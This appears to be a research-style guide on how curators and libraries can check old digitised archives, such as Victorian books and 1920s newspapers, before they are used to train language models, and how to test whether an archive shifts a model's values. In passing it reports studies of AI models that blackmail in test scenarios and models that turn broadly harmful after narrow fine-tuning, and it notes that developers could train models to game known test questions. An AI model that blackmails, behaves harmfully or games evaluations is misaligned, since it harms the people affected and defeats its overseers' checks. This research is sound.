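- Conversations in which Claude advised a user on the user's own dilemma worked as well as direct training, with about a twenty-eighth of the text.
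- Documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave), together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training directly on the test scenarios had another weakness. It improved scores on those tests but not on separate audits of the model's behaviour. A developer who trains a model on a list of well-known prejudices and then tests it on the same list could easily conclude that the archive had done no harm.

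The success of the stories seems to conflict with the poor results for fiction in *Alignment Pretraining*. The difference may arise because Kutasov and colleagues used larger models and because many of their stories explain the character's reasons for acting well. If reasons help a lesson generalise, sermons and editorials could have an influence out of proportion to their number, because most of their text gives reasons. However, all the successful material in both studies was about AI.

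Lindsey (2026) is more cautious about post-training in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a later assessment from the same company. Lindsey writes that alignment training often carries over badly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods generalise well and others hardly at all, but it means a developer can't assume that post-training will have undone whatever an archive added.

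The text a model trains on before post-training can also change what it learns from post-training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about how an AI should behave, after pretraining but before the usual fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning could develop different values, depending on which documents they had trained on first. An archive might have a weaker version of this effect. Suppose the fine-tuning conversations show a polite assistant that does what people ask. A model trained mostly on modern text might generalise from them to respecting each person's choices, while one trained on a large amount of Victorian text might generalise to deferring to the head of the household.

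## What should curators check before training on an archive?

Curators should look for problems before training starts, because developers can't easily remove a text from a finished model and post-training may not undo its effects. They should check dates and OCR quality first. A table of text by decade will be wrong if the dates are wrong, and a program that searches for harmful passages will make mistakes on pages that OCR has garbled.

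| Step | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Dates | Later text passes for old text |
| Composition | One library, newspaper or decade supplies most of the text |
| Transcription | Columns run together, or words appear that were never on the page |
| Content | A modern filter flags harmless passages and misses hostile ones |
| Treatment | The remedy does more damage than the passage |
| Documentation | Later users can't tell what the archive contains |

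### Dates

A text can have four dates that matter, and a catalogue entry often gives only one.

| Date | What it shows | Mistake if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Which period the opinions come from | A medieval sermon printed in 1880 counts as Victorian |
| First publication | When the public could first read the text | A private diary from 1860, first printed in 1950, counts as part of public debate in 1860 |
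| Edition | When the wording on the scanned page was settled | A modern introduction passes for part of an old book |
| Digitisation | What the scanning process may have added | The model learns to write "Digitized by Google", as TimeCapsuleLLM did |

Curators need a text's date of composition to know whose values it expresses. Developers of historical models also need the date of the edition, because editors and translators can add later knowledge to an old work.

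Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of two later events to series that the catalogue dates by the year they began. They had filtered the Harvard collection by the main date in each catalogue entry, which is the year of printing for an ordinary book. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* began in 1789, so a volume from the late twentieth century could carry that date and pass the filter.

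When the researchers asked an early version of the model about the US Civil Rights Act, it correctly gave the year as 1964 and said that the act had abolished segregation. They found a likely source in the House journal, in a passage that credits Martin Luther King and others with the Civil Rights Act, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and the fair housing law of 1968. The volume therefore dates from at least 55 years after the model's cutoff date. The second version of the model answered slightly differently. Another leak, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, probably came from a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. The researchers haven't yet found the source of a third, about the International Labour Organization.

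The catalogue contained enough information to prevent this. It has a field for the type of date, which Cargnelutti and colleagues used to leave periodicals out of their count by decade. A curator could follow the same rule and reject any series volume without its own date. But about a third of the Harvard records had no usable date in that count, so a strict rule would discard much old text along with the new. Reading the year from the title page would save much of it, if the title pages are still in the text.

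Catalogue dates can also be wrong for individual books. For *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur checked 3,978 documents that had reached the Internet Archive from outside the Polish digital libraries. Thirteen were scans of modern editions, but their date fields did not show this. Kocur selected other works from Wolne Lektury, a free online library, by the literary period the library assigns them. This let in eleven volumes of Proust, in a Polish translation from the late 1930s, and 79 other translations recent enough to still be in copyright.

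Searching the text for modern words catches some of these errors. Before cleaning, 331 of Kocur's documents contained the word "hitler", and afterwards none did. But curators have to test each search term on real period text. Kocur dropped "stalin" from the list because it was a surname in the press of 1914. Years are also unreliable evidence of a modern text. In one encyclopedia, OCR had turned 1289 into 1989, and a genuine report from 1908 described a loan that would run until 1968. Kocur therefore counted weak signs, such as a late year, only when the document also used the newer Polish spelling. A modern text without modern words or dates will still pass, and Kocur estimates that known late text makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the final corpus.

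A modern footnote in an old book is harder to find. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's training text with a program that judged whole documents, and a few modern pages would barely change the score of a long book. Such pages may be how talkie learned about the United Nations. Lowry-Duda and colleagues' classifier is a partial remedy. It separates introductions, indexes and similar pages from the main text of the Harvard books, so a curator could check only the introductions or leave them out. The classifier was 97% accurate, but its training examples were synthetic, so it may do worse on real scans.

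### Composition

Once the dates are settled, a curator can count the tokens by decade, place, language, genre and source. Counting documents instead can mislead. In Kocur's corpus, books and pamphlets make up 2% of the scanned documents but 10% of the text.

Long lists of sources can hide how concentrated a corpus is. A simple measure of this is the effective number of sources:

N = 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of tokens from source i, and Σ is the sum over all sources. If two sources supply half the tokens each, N is 1 / (0.25 + 0.25), or 2. If one supplies 90% and the other 10%, N is 1 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2. TypewriterLM has ten sources, but the Harvard books supply 97.7% of its tokens, so N is about 1.05. The same formula works for languages or any other grouping.

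| Corpus and grouping | Groups | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, by source | 10 | 97.7% | 1.05 |
| Kocur's Polish corpus, by provider of the scans | 14 | 78.6% | 1.6 |
| Common Corpus, by collection | 6 | 44.3% | 3.6 |
| Harvard books, by language | 379 | 43.8% | 4.1 |

An effective number near 1 means that nearly all the text depends on one library's purchases, one scanning programme and one catalogue. A fault in how that catalogue dates series, for example, can affect almost the whole corpus. The corpus can still contain many points of view, since the Harvard books have a great many authors. The effective number also depends on how the curator groups the text. Kocur's corpus would presumably have a much higher number if each newspaper counted as a separate source.

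The effective number barely reflects small sources, although a small source can dominate a model's answers on a subject that little else covers. Curators should therefore publish the full tables as well. They should also combine the tables, because an apparent change over time may be a change of source. Kocur found this with spelling. In Lwów, one newspaper used the newer form of a common word ending 5% of the time and another 98% of the time. When Kocur plotted spelling by city and decade, the largest newspaper typically supplied nearly half of the words behind each point, so the curves depended on which newspapers filled each decade. Attitudes to working wives could appear to change between the 1890s and the 1900s for the same reason.

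Cleaning changes an archive's composition, so a curator needs composition tables from before and after cleaning. Kocur's cleaning dropped lines with few alphabetic words, and those lines held 52% of the digits in the text, so the corpus now has fewer price lists and tables than the original pages. Luo and colleagues kept only Harvard books that scored above 92 for OCR quality, while the collection averaged about 88. They also deleted paragraphs of fewer than 100 characters, which probably removed a lot of quick dialogue from the novels.

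### Transcription

The token tables can make a badly transcribed archive look more useful than it is. Levine and colleagues found that raw OCR gives only 30% of the learning efficiency of human transcription, and cleaned text gives about 70%. They averaged results from 63 tests of general ability, so nobody knows whether bad OCR weakens an archive's effect on values by as much.

Character error rates can miss the worst damage. Kocur drew twenty passages at random from twelve documents and tried to correct them by hand. In the eleven that could be corrected, only 0.68% of the characters were wrong. The other nine were beyond repair, mostly because OCR had mixed up the layout, for example by reading straight across two newspaper columns. Each line looked fine by itself, so an automatic check for misspelled words would have passed most of this text. Twenty passages are too few for a precise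 estimate, but the sample shows why someone has to read whole passages, ideally alongside the page images, which Kocur didn't have.

Vision-language models, which combine image recognition with a language model, make fewer errors of this kind if the page is first cut into separate articles and advertisements, but they can introduce a different kind. Conventional OCR mostly matches shapes to letters, so a damaged word usually comes out as nonsense. A vision-language model chooses each token based partly on the image and partly on what is likely to come next. Where the print is faint, it relies more on what is likely, which it learned mainly from modern text. Levine and colleagues found that such models inserted modern facts into their pre-1931 corpus, and are now building their own OCR system for old text.

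The same mechanism could alter the opinions in a text. Suppose an editorial from 1925 says that a wife "ought not to work", and a fold in the paper hides the word "not". A conventional OCR program might print a few stray symbols there. A vision-language model might instead write "ought to work", which reverses the meaning but reads fluently and would pass any spelling check.

Cargnelutti and colleagues released two transcriptions of the Boston newspapers, one from a conventional program and one from a vision-language model. The second has about 11% more tokens. Much of the extra text is probably genuine, because the model can read damaged and decorative type, but some may be invented. A curator can search for names, years and whole phrases that appear only in the second version and check them against the scans. Active History's *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026) reports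 that some newer programs make this easier by giving the position of each word on the page. It also advises libraries to be careful with commercial services, since at least one keeps the models its customers train and the documents they used.

### Harmful content

Classifiers for harmful text are trained on recent examples, mostly from the web, and they make predictable mistakes on old print. Arnett, Jones and colleagues tested one such classifier on a sample of library text for *Toxicity of the Commons*. It gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and to harmless uses of words such as "fear" and "army". Lists of banned words can also flag harmless text. In one newspaper collection, for example, "bitch" always meant a female dog or another animal.

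Some of these mistakes come from changes in meaning. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, warn that language models tend to treat words that are offensive today as if they always had been. To reduce this bias, they hid each word from the model, showed it only the dictionary definitions and asked whether some were offensive and others not. After further checks, they reduced more than 21,000 candidates to 19 words, including "snowflake" and "ratchet". That is far too few to screen an archive, but curators could use the list to test a classifier. A classifier that flags an 1890 advertisement for a ratchet is applying a modern meaning to the word.

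The list is less useful for finding hostile passages that a classifier misses. It mostly covers words that later became insults, because the newspapers that Franzese and colleagues used for the older period seldom printed abusive language except in quotations. Much of the contempt in old books is also expressed in polite words, so no list of insults would find it.

Arnett, Jones and colleagues built Celadon, a classifier that rates library text for violence and four kinds of discrimination (by race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability). They first rated a small set of passages themselves, on a scale from 0 to 3. Of the three language models they tried, Llama 3.1 agreed most closely with their ratings, so they used it to rate two million passages from 13 collections, then trained Celadon on about 640,000 of these ratings. Celadon is roughly forty times as fast as Llama,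 which makes it practical for a whole archive.

Celadon is 93% to 98.5% accurate on the four kinds of discrimination, but most passages have a score of 0, so a program that always answered 0 would be right about 88% to 98% of the time. When the researchers gave each score level equal weight, accuracy was between 70% and 75%. The test's correct answers also came from Llama, which the researchers had compared with human ratings on only about 15 passages. Celadon is therefore useful for finding passages that someone should read, but a poor basis for deleting them automatically.

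Curators still need people to read a random sample, preferably with the charged words unmarked, as in *Wieszcz-XIX*. Replacing these readers with a language model is risky because the five models Kocur tried disagreed widely. When Kocur slightly changed the definition of prejudice between two rounds, no model's rate moved by more than 1.7 percentage points, so the choice of model mattered far more than this change of wording.

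Screening for abuse also won't show which values an archive promotes. A calm editorial against working wives, for example, may contain no abuse. To measure those values, a curator could choose a few subjects, draw passages on each from every decade, and count those for and against. The score that Ceron and colleagues used for modern political text would work here too.

### Removing, labelling, rewriting, reweighting or keeping

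A curator who finds a passage that could cause harm has five main options. The table shows how each would apply to a 1925 newspaper editorial against married women taking paid work.

| Treatment | What the model would train on |
|---|---|
| Remove | Nothing from the editorial |
| Label | The editorial, with a date, source or warning |
| Rewrite | A milder editorial, perhaps one in favour of working wives |
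| Reweight | The editorial, and several copies of replies that disagree with it |
| Keep | The editorial as printed |

**Removing** a passage is the most reliable way to stop a model from learning it. This makes most sense where the text could hurt living people or their families, as with medical files or private letters. For names and other personal details, replacement may be enough, and Langlais and colleagues did this in Common Corpus with an automatic tool. But archives are small compared with the web, so each deletion removes a larger share of the text. Filters can also remove text that should be kept. *Toxicity of the Commons* cites evidence that blocking pornographic websites also reduced the amount of text from LGBTQ people and in African American English. In an archive, a filter might delete an anti-slavery newspaper because it quotes the slaveholders it attacks.

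**Labelling** keeps the text and adds information to it. Some labels are only for developers. Lowry-Duda and colleagues marked the language, duplicate passages and supporting pages of the Harvard books so that each developer can choose what to leave out. Other labels become part of the training text. Arnett, Jones and colleagues used Llama to write warnings for mildly harmful passages, in the language of the original, explaining why the content might be harmful on moral, legal or cultural grounds. The warnings are meant to help a model reason about such views. However, they tested the classifier and not a model trained on the labelled text, so it isn't known whether a warning makes a model less likely to adopt the opinion it accompanies. The warnings could also all teach the model the same modern commentary.

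They reserved rewriting for the worst passages. Rewriting can let a small corpus keep a text's facts and style while removing its hostility. But when a passage contained little except the hostile belief, Llama sometimes replaced the whole argument with its opposite. A 1925 editor who opposed working wives would then appear to have supported them, and a model would learn something false about 1925. If a curator rewrites a text, the record should give the new version a modern date of composition.

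The treatment depends on the sum of the five scores. Passages that total 7 or more are rewritten, while those that total 4 to 6, or score 3 on one scale and 0 on the others, get a warning. Each scale has a maximum of 3, so a passage must score on at least three scales to be rewritten. A tract calling for hatred of Jews could score 3 for religion, 3 for race and 0 on the other scales, and would get only a warning. The editorial would probably score 2 for gender and get no treatment. The researchers set lenient thresholds to preserve historical text, and they expect other users to change them.

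**Reweighting** leaves every text intact and changes how often the model trains on it. This could partly correct for the fact that editors got into print more easily than factory workers. But it can't add voices that the archive lacks, and it works badly for those that are very rare. The Old Bailey trials make up 0.07% of TypewriterLM's corpus. To raise them to 5%, Luo and colleagues would have had to repeat them more than 70 times, or discard almost 99% of everything else. So much repetition would probably lead the model to memorise particular trials.

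The case for keeping everything in an archive is strongest for historical models. Kocur argues in *Wieszcz-XIX* that suppressing the period's prejudices would make a model less useful for the research it is meant to support. A historian studying antisemitism in 1890, for example, needs a model that reproduces it. Kocur also accepts that the model is dangerous in other hands, and recommends against putting it in a public chatbot without a filter and a visible explanation. The case for keeping everything is much weaker for a commercial assistant, whose users mostly want advice rather than historical evidence.

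Curators should also check whether the library should have offered the text in the first place. In *Lessons from Archives* (2020), Jo and Gebru argue that people who collect data for machine learning should learn from archivists, who have long experience with questions of consent, power and privacy. A patient described in an asylum's casebook did not agree to its publication, let alone to its use in a chatbot. A colonial photograph or a recorded ceremony may matter to a community that still exists. These objections apply even if the copyright has expired. Before releasing such records, a library can ask any living descendants or recognised community of the people described. The objection is weaker for most printed books and newspapers, because their authors meant the public to read them.

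For a general-purpose model, the best default is probably to keep the original wording, label it and adjust its weight in the training data, because a later curator can reverse all three choices. Curators should remove text only for privacy or serious harm, and should rarely rewrite it.

### Documentation

Later users can judge these decisions only if the curator writes them down. A good dataset record would contain:

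- the four dates for each text, and where each date came from
- the composition tables, before and after cleaning
- the holding library, the route by which the text was digitised, and the copyright status
- the transcription program and its version, the measured error rates, and the original transcription if there is a newer one
- every filter, its threshold, and how much text it removed
- the definition of harmful content, who or what applied it, and what happened to the passages found
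- a contact for people who want something corrected or removed.

Existing releases already do much of this. Cargnelutti and colleagues used a prefix to mark the program-generated fields for the Harvard books, so users can tell them from librarians' entries. They also warn that a book in the public domain in the United States may still be in copyright elsewhere. Kocur published a list of the excluded documents and the rules for excluding them. He also stored the full text separately from the permanent archive of identifiers, because nobody can withdraw a document from a permanent archive, even after a valid complaint.

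The legal duties are lighter. Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Its July 2025 template for the summary covers public datasets, licensed data, web pages, user data, synthetic data and other sources. Developers must name the largest public datasets, but they can give the total amount of text in very broad bands.

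The template does not require developers to break down the text by when it was written. A developer who bought and scanned a million books could therefore comply without revealing whether they date from 1880 or 1980. The duty also falls on the developer, not the library that supplied the scans. But if the library publishes a full record, the developer can easily refer to it, and a table of tokens by decade would add only a few lines to the summary.

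## How can curators test whether an archive has changed a model?

The most reliable test is to train small models that differ only in whether their training text includes the archive, and then ask them the same questions. Comparing two versions of a commercial model won't work, because developers change many things between versions. The small test is affordable, but it can easily miss the small effect expected from an archive that makes up 2% of the training tokens. Most of the planning therefore goes into choosing how many questions and training runs to use.

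### Training the paired models

All the models should train on the same number of tokens. In the design below, 90% of the text is modern web text that every model shares, and only the other 10% varies.

| Archive share | Shared web text | Archive text | Matched modern text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 2% | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 0% |

The matched text should differ from the archive only in age. It should have recent books in place of old books and recent newspapers in place of old ones, cover similar subjects, and contain a similar rate of OCR errors. Otherwise, a difference between the models could come from edited print or bad scans, as with talkie and its modern twin. Most recent books are in copyright, so the tester may have to use openly licensed ones.

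The closest existing template is *Alignment Pretraining*, but it differs from this design in two ways. Tice and colleagues added their synthetic documents to the ordinary text, so the models given those documents trained on about 1% more tokens than the others. They kept the total constant only for the filtered model, by repeating some of the documents left after filtering. An extra 1% probably makes little difference, but an extra 10% could. They also trained each model only once, because of the cost.

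Repeat runs are necessary because two models trained on identical text can still give different answers. A random seed (a number that starts the computer's random choices) determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training documents. The tester should use the same five seeds at each of the four shares, which would make 20 models.

Each run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a type of AI chip. Computing time is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a model with one billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, would need about 105 hours, and all 20 models would need about 2,100. A 2% share of each model's training data would be 400 million tokens, or about 1,600 Harvard volumes, so the tester would use a sample with the same mix of decades and genres as the full archive.

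A university group could use existing training software. On 30 November 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released five open base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* says the release includes the training code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training. Starting from a late checkpoint would save money, but it would place the archive near the end of training, where text tends to have more influence. The tester should therefore add the archive at the stage where the developer intends to use it.

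The tester then gives every model the same post-training, with the same conversations and preference judgments in the same order. The judgments must come from a fixed set, because the post-training data would differ between models if another model graded each one's own answers, as Claude did for talkie. The tester asks the questions before and after post-training to see how much of any change remains.

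### Choosing the questions

The test needs moral questions with poll results from known dates, factual questions whose correct answer has changed, and open-ended requests that show how a model frames an issue.

Old polls supply few usable moral questions. Yakura and colleagues started with about 420 candidate wordings and ended up with 41 items, from which they chose their twelve. They dropped a question about whether people had been to church in the past week, for example, because it concerns behaviour rather than whether churchgoing is good. They reworded others. A 1936 question about "the birth control movement" became one about married couples limiting the number of their children, since few people today would recognise the movement. A curator can reuse these rules but should add some items on which opinion has hardly changed since the 1930s. If the archive appears to change the answers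 to those items as much as the others, the test is probably flawed.

For the factual questions, the tester can use the four answer options from Guan and colleagues' medical test: current, outdated, simply wrong and "I don't know". These options help the tester distinguish outdated beliefs from ordinary mistakes.

For an open request, curators might ask each model to write a letter of advice to a couple who disagree about whether the wife should take a job. Raters who don't know which model wrote the letter then record whether its advice is based on duty, rights, honour or harm. If a language model does the rating, people need to check its ratings on a sample first. Yakura and colleagues did this for a simpler task, giving guesses about a model's answers a score from 0 to 5. Their three human raters gave identical scores to only 58% of the guesses, though they never differed by more than one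 point.

Each question needs a modern, a neutral and a period wording, as in these invented examples:

| Wording | Question |
|---|---|
| Modern | My husband's salary covers our bills. Should I go back to work? |
| Neutral | Should a married woman take a paid job if her household does not need the money? |
| Period | Ought a wife to engage in business when her husband is well able to provide for her? |

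A base model may continue a question with more questions, so before post-training the tester should turn each one into an unfinished sentence. The tester should also ask what most Americans thought in 1936, to measure knowledge of the past separately. The results could then follow several patterns:

| Change as the archive's share rises | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| More accurate answers about 1936, same answers to undated questions | The archive has added knowledge without changing the model's values |
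| More old answers, but only to period wording | The model links old views with old language, and few users will notice |
| More old answers to neutral wording, by no more than the archive's share | The model is averaging its sources, as the formula for the ideal case predicts |
| More old answers to neutral or modern wording, by more than the archive's share | The old views have spread to prompts that don't resemble the archive |
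| More outdated facts, same moral verdicts | Factual priors have changed, but not values |
| Same verdicts, but more appeals to duty and fewer to rights | Only the moral framing has changed |
| A change in the base model that post-training removes | Post-training has covered these questions, but perhaps not other tasks |

A model without the archive may misunderstand period wording and answer almost at random, which could look like a difference in values. The tester should therefore count irrelevant answers separately.

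### How many answers are enough?

In the earlier example about working wives, an archive with 2% of the tokens raised the probability of the older answer from 10% to 11.6% for a neutrally worded question. The number of independent answers needed from each model to detect such a rise is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

- p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the older answer without and with the archive.
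- 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of a false alarm if the models don't differ.
- 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the rise if it is real.

With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.116, this gives 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1025) / 0.000256, or about 5,900 answers per model. The number falls quickly as the effect grows:

| Weight of the archive in the answer | Probability of the older answer | Independent answers needed per model |
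|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (the English Harvard books, read once) | 10.6% | 46,000 |
| 2% | 11.6% | 5,900 |
| 5% | 14% | 1,030 |
| 10% | 18% | 290 |
| 50% (a prompt in strongly period wording) | 50% | 17 |

Getting 5,900 answers from a small model takes very little time, but making them independent is hard. If a tester asks one question 5,900 times, the result is a precise measurement of that question and says little about the model's values in general. The usual correction is:

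effective number of answers = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of answers per question, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the answers to one question are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the tester spreads 5,900 answers over the 41 items that survived Yakura and colleagues' screening, about 144 per item, and ρ is 0.2, the answers are equivalent to only about 200 independent ones. That is enough to detect a rise from 10% to 20%, but not to 11.6%. More answers per item would barely help, because with 41 items the equivalent number of independent answers can never exceed 41 / 0.2, or 205. Asking every model the same items recovers some of the lost precision, since an item that tends to attract the older answer will do so in all of them, but any further gain requires more items.

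Differences between seeds cause a similar problem. Suppose the percentage of older answers has a standard deviation of two points across seeds. Two models could then easily differ by more than 1.6 points by chance, however many questions they answered. Detecting a true difference of 1.6 points would take about 25 seeds at each share. The error bars in *Alignment Pretraining* don't cover this, because they show variation across eight ways of formatting the prompt. The paper cites evidence that training is surprisingly stable across seeds, but a tester should measure this before relying on it.

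The larger shares in the design help with both problems. At a 10% share the expected rise is eight points, which is large enough to detect with a few seeds and a few hundred independent answers. The tester can estimate the effect of a 2% share from the trend. If small sources have no effect on the model, as Gu and colleagues found for invented biographies, that estimate will be too high, so the test should also include the 2% and 5% models.

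The tester should also choose one main comparison in advance. Asking three kinds of question in three wordings, before and after post-training, gives 18 comparisons. At the 5% level, about one of them would look significant even if the archive had no effect.

### What survey questions miss

A model's survey answers can depend heavily on how the tester collects them. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested four models with between seven and nine billion parameters on 143 questions from the World Values Survey. Libovický scaled every answer from 0 to 1 and calculated the mean squared difference between groups, which was 0.009 between Americans and Britons and 0.069 between Germans and Iranians.

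One of the models, Mistral, differed from Americans by only 0.022 when it reasoned before answering and chose each token at random according to its probability, so it looked like a Western country. When it reasoned but always took the most probable token, the difference was 0.188, which is larger than the difference between Germans and Iranians. Libovický recommends letting the model reason first and drawing at least 100 random samples, whereas most earlier studies used between one and ten.

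In a paired test, every model has the same settings, so some of this error should cancel out, but perhaps not all of it, because an archive could affect a model's most probable answer and its less common ones differently. The tester should run the main comparison with two settings chosen beforehand. With open models, the tester can also skip sampling and read the probability of each answer directly. But Libovický cites research showing that, after post-training, the probability of the first token may not match the answer a model writes out.

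The same study measured how answers to different questions were correlated. For example, people who want religion to have a larger role in society may be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. The models' answers were linked in different ways from people's, and often more rigidly. With the first setting, Mistral's average answers were the closest to Americans', but the links between its answers differed from the American links much more than any two countries' links differed from each other. These links would be worth measuring in a paired test, because a model might learn a whole set of connected opinions from an archive even if each opinion shifts only slightly.

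A more basic weakness is that a model may support a value when asked about it and then write other text that conflicts with it. Libovický knows of no method that solves this, but behavioural tasks can show some of the conflict. A tester could give the models pairs of job applications that are identical except that one applicant mentions a husband, and count how often that applicant ranks lower. The tester should also ask the models to explain their choices, because Ai2's *FairStress* benchmark, from October 2026, showed that models defended their decisions differently for different demographic groups, even when the decisions looked fair.

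Very small models may be unable to compare two applications sensibly. Curators can instead ask the model to write a short reference for a married woman and another for a married man, which is easier. Raters can then count how often each reference mentions ability or home life.

### Tracing an answer back to documents

If the models differ, the curator will want to know which documents caused the difference. Researchers use data attribution to try to trace a model's output to the training documents that contributed to it. Ideally, they would retrain the model without a document and see whether the output changed. Doing this for millions of documents would take far too much computation, so they estimate the effect instead. Gradient methods calculate how training on a document would adjust the model's parameters and whether that adjustment would make the output more likely. Other methods search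 for documents that resemble the output in wording, meaning or the internal activity they produce in the model.

Training data attribution methods often disagree about which documents mattered. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve of them on seven fine-tuned models and found moderate agreement between methods of the same type but little between methods of different types.

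Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by fine-tuning a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. A gradient method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10% of the right documents when each fact had 50. Comparing the model's internal representations worked poorly throughout, while simple word matching did well because the invented facts contained distinctive names. Two changes to the gradient calculations added 35 to 72 percentage points to the share of correct documents found, so the methods may improve quickly. Opposition to working wives would still be hard to trace, because thousands of documents express it and no distinctive name connects them.

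Even a text whose meaning closely matches a behaviour may not have produced it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on bad advice in one field. They located patterns of internal activity that cause this, then searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated them. The search returned stories about villains, domination and manipulation, which seemed to fit the harmful behaviour.

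But when they fine-tuned three models on the human-written documents, fewer than 5% of the answers were harmful, and many of the others were incoherent. They then had a language model write questions and answers based on the same documents. Training on these raised the rate of harmful answers in one model to 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents. The subject matter therefore contributed, but only when it was presented as a conversation or worded by a language model.

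This result has limits. The models were already set up for conversations, so web pages may have been a poor format for fine-tuning them. The researchers also didn't have the models' real pretraining data, and they describe their attribution as correlational.

A curator who finds a thousand editorials that resemble a model's answer should therefore treat them only as possible causes of it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which estimates of a document's influence corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing it or changing its weight. The tester can check the effect directly by retraining one of the small models without the thousand editorials and another without a thousand random documents from the archive, then seeing whether the older answers become less common by a larger margin in the first.

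### Searching open training data

For a few open models, anyone can search the training data for an output's exact words. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), which covers Ai2's own models, highlights passages of a response that appear word for word in the training text and shows the documents that contain them. According to GeekWire, the researchers say that a match does not prove that the document caused the output.

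Ai2 has continued to publish its training data. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3*, from November 2025, users can trace the newer models back to their data, and outside groups were using this access in 2026. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reports that dialogue-rich writing had an unusually large influence on a model's social reasoning. In September, Ai2 described how the company Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to individual post-training examples.

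Infini-gram mini, a search system that Xu, Liu and colleagues present in a 2025 paper of the same name, covers much more text but isn't tied to one model. According to *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*, its index is 83 terabytes and includes the web snapshots that Common Crawl, a public archive, made between January and July 2025. Those snapshots are older than the Boston newspaper dataset, so they can't show whether the dataset's text has since spread across the web.

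Exact search is more useful for checking the paired test than for finding an attitude, because people can express an attitude in many ways and OCR errors break up many matches. If the shared web text already contains copies of the archive's books, the model without the archive was trained on some of them too, and the test will underestimate the archive's effect. The tester should also search for the test questions, because developers' training data often contains published tests.

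### Limits of a small test

An archive may affect a large model more or less than a small one. A test on a small model could miss a real effect because small models can ignore small sources. Tice and colleagues also cite evidence that behaviour learned in pretraining becomes harder to change as models and datasets grow. But a commercial developer's post-training is much more thorough than anything a library could copy, and might remove an effect that the small test found. Repeating the test at two or three sizes would at least show whether the effect grows or shrinks as model size increases.

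If the test finds no change, the report should give the largest change the test could have missed, because "no effect" could just mean that the test was too small. A result such as "no increase above five percentage points" is more useful to a developer.

Outsiders also rarely know what share of a commercial model's training text comes from an archive, how many times the model trained on that text, or what the filters removed. Without this information, they can't choose a realistic share of archive text for the small models.

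### What a library could ask for in return

A library can ask for this information before it hands over its scans. It has little bargaining power over text it has already released to everyone, but many libraries still hold unreleased scans, better transcriptions or detailed catalogue data that developers want. An access agreement could require the developer to:

- report the archive's share of tokens at each stage of training, the number of passes, and how much text from each decade survived filtering
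- pay for a paired test, or run one to a plan that the library has approved
- let an independent tester question the base model as well as the finished assistant
- keep the library's document identifiers, so that a tester can remove particular texts and retrain a small model
- allow the library to publish the results, whatever they are
- repeat the main questions when it releases a major new version.

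The library should keep some of its questions private, because a developer could otherwise train the model to answer them well without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

Developers may refuse to reveal their data mixtures, which they treat as trade secrets. As a reasonable compromise, an independent tester could see the figures in confidence and publish only the differences between the models. Small libraries probably can't obtain even that alone, since a developer can go to another collection or buy second-hand books. A group of national libraries would be in a stronger position, especially for languages in which they hold most of the printed text.
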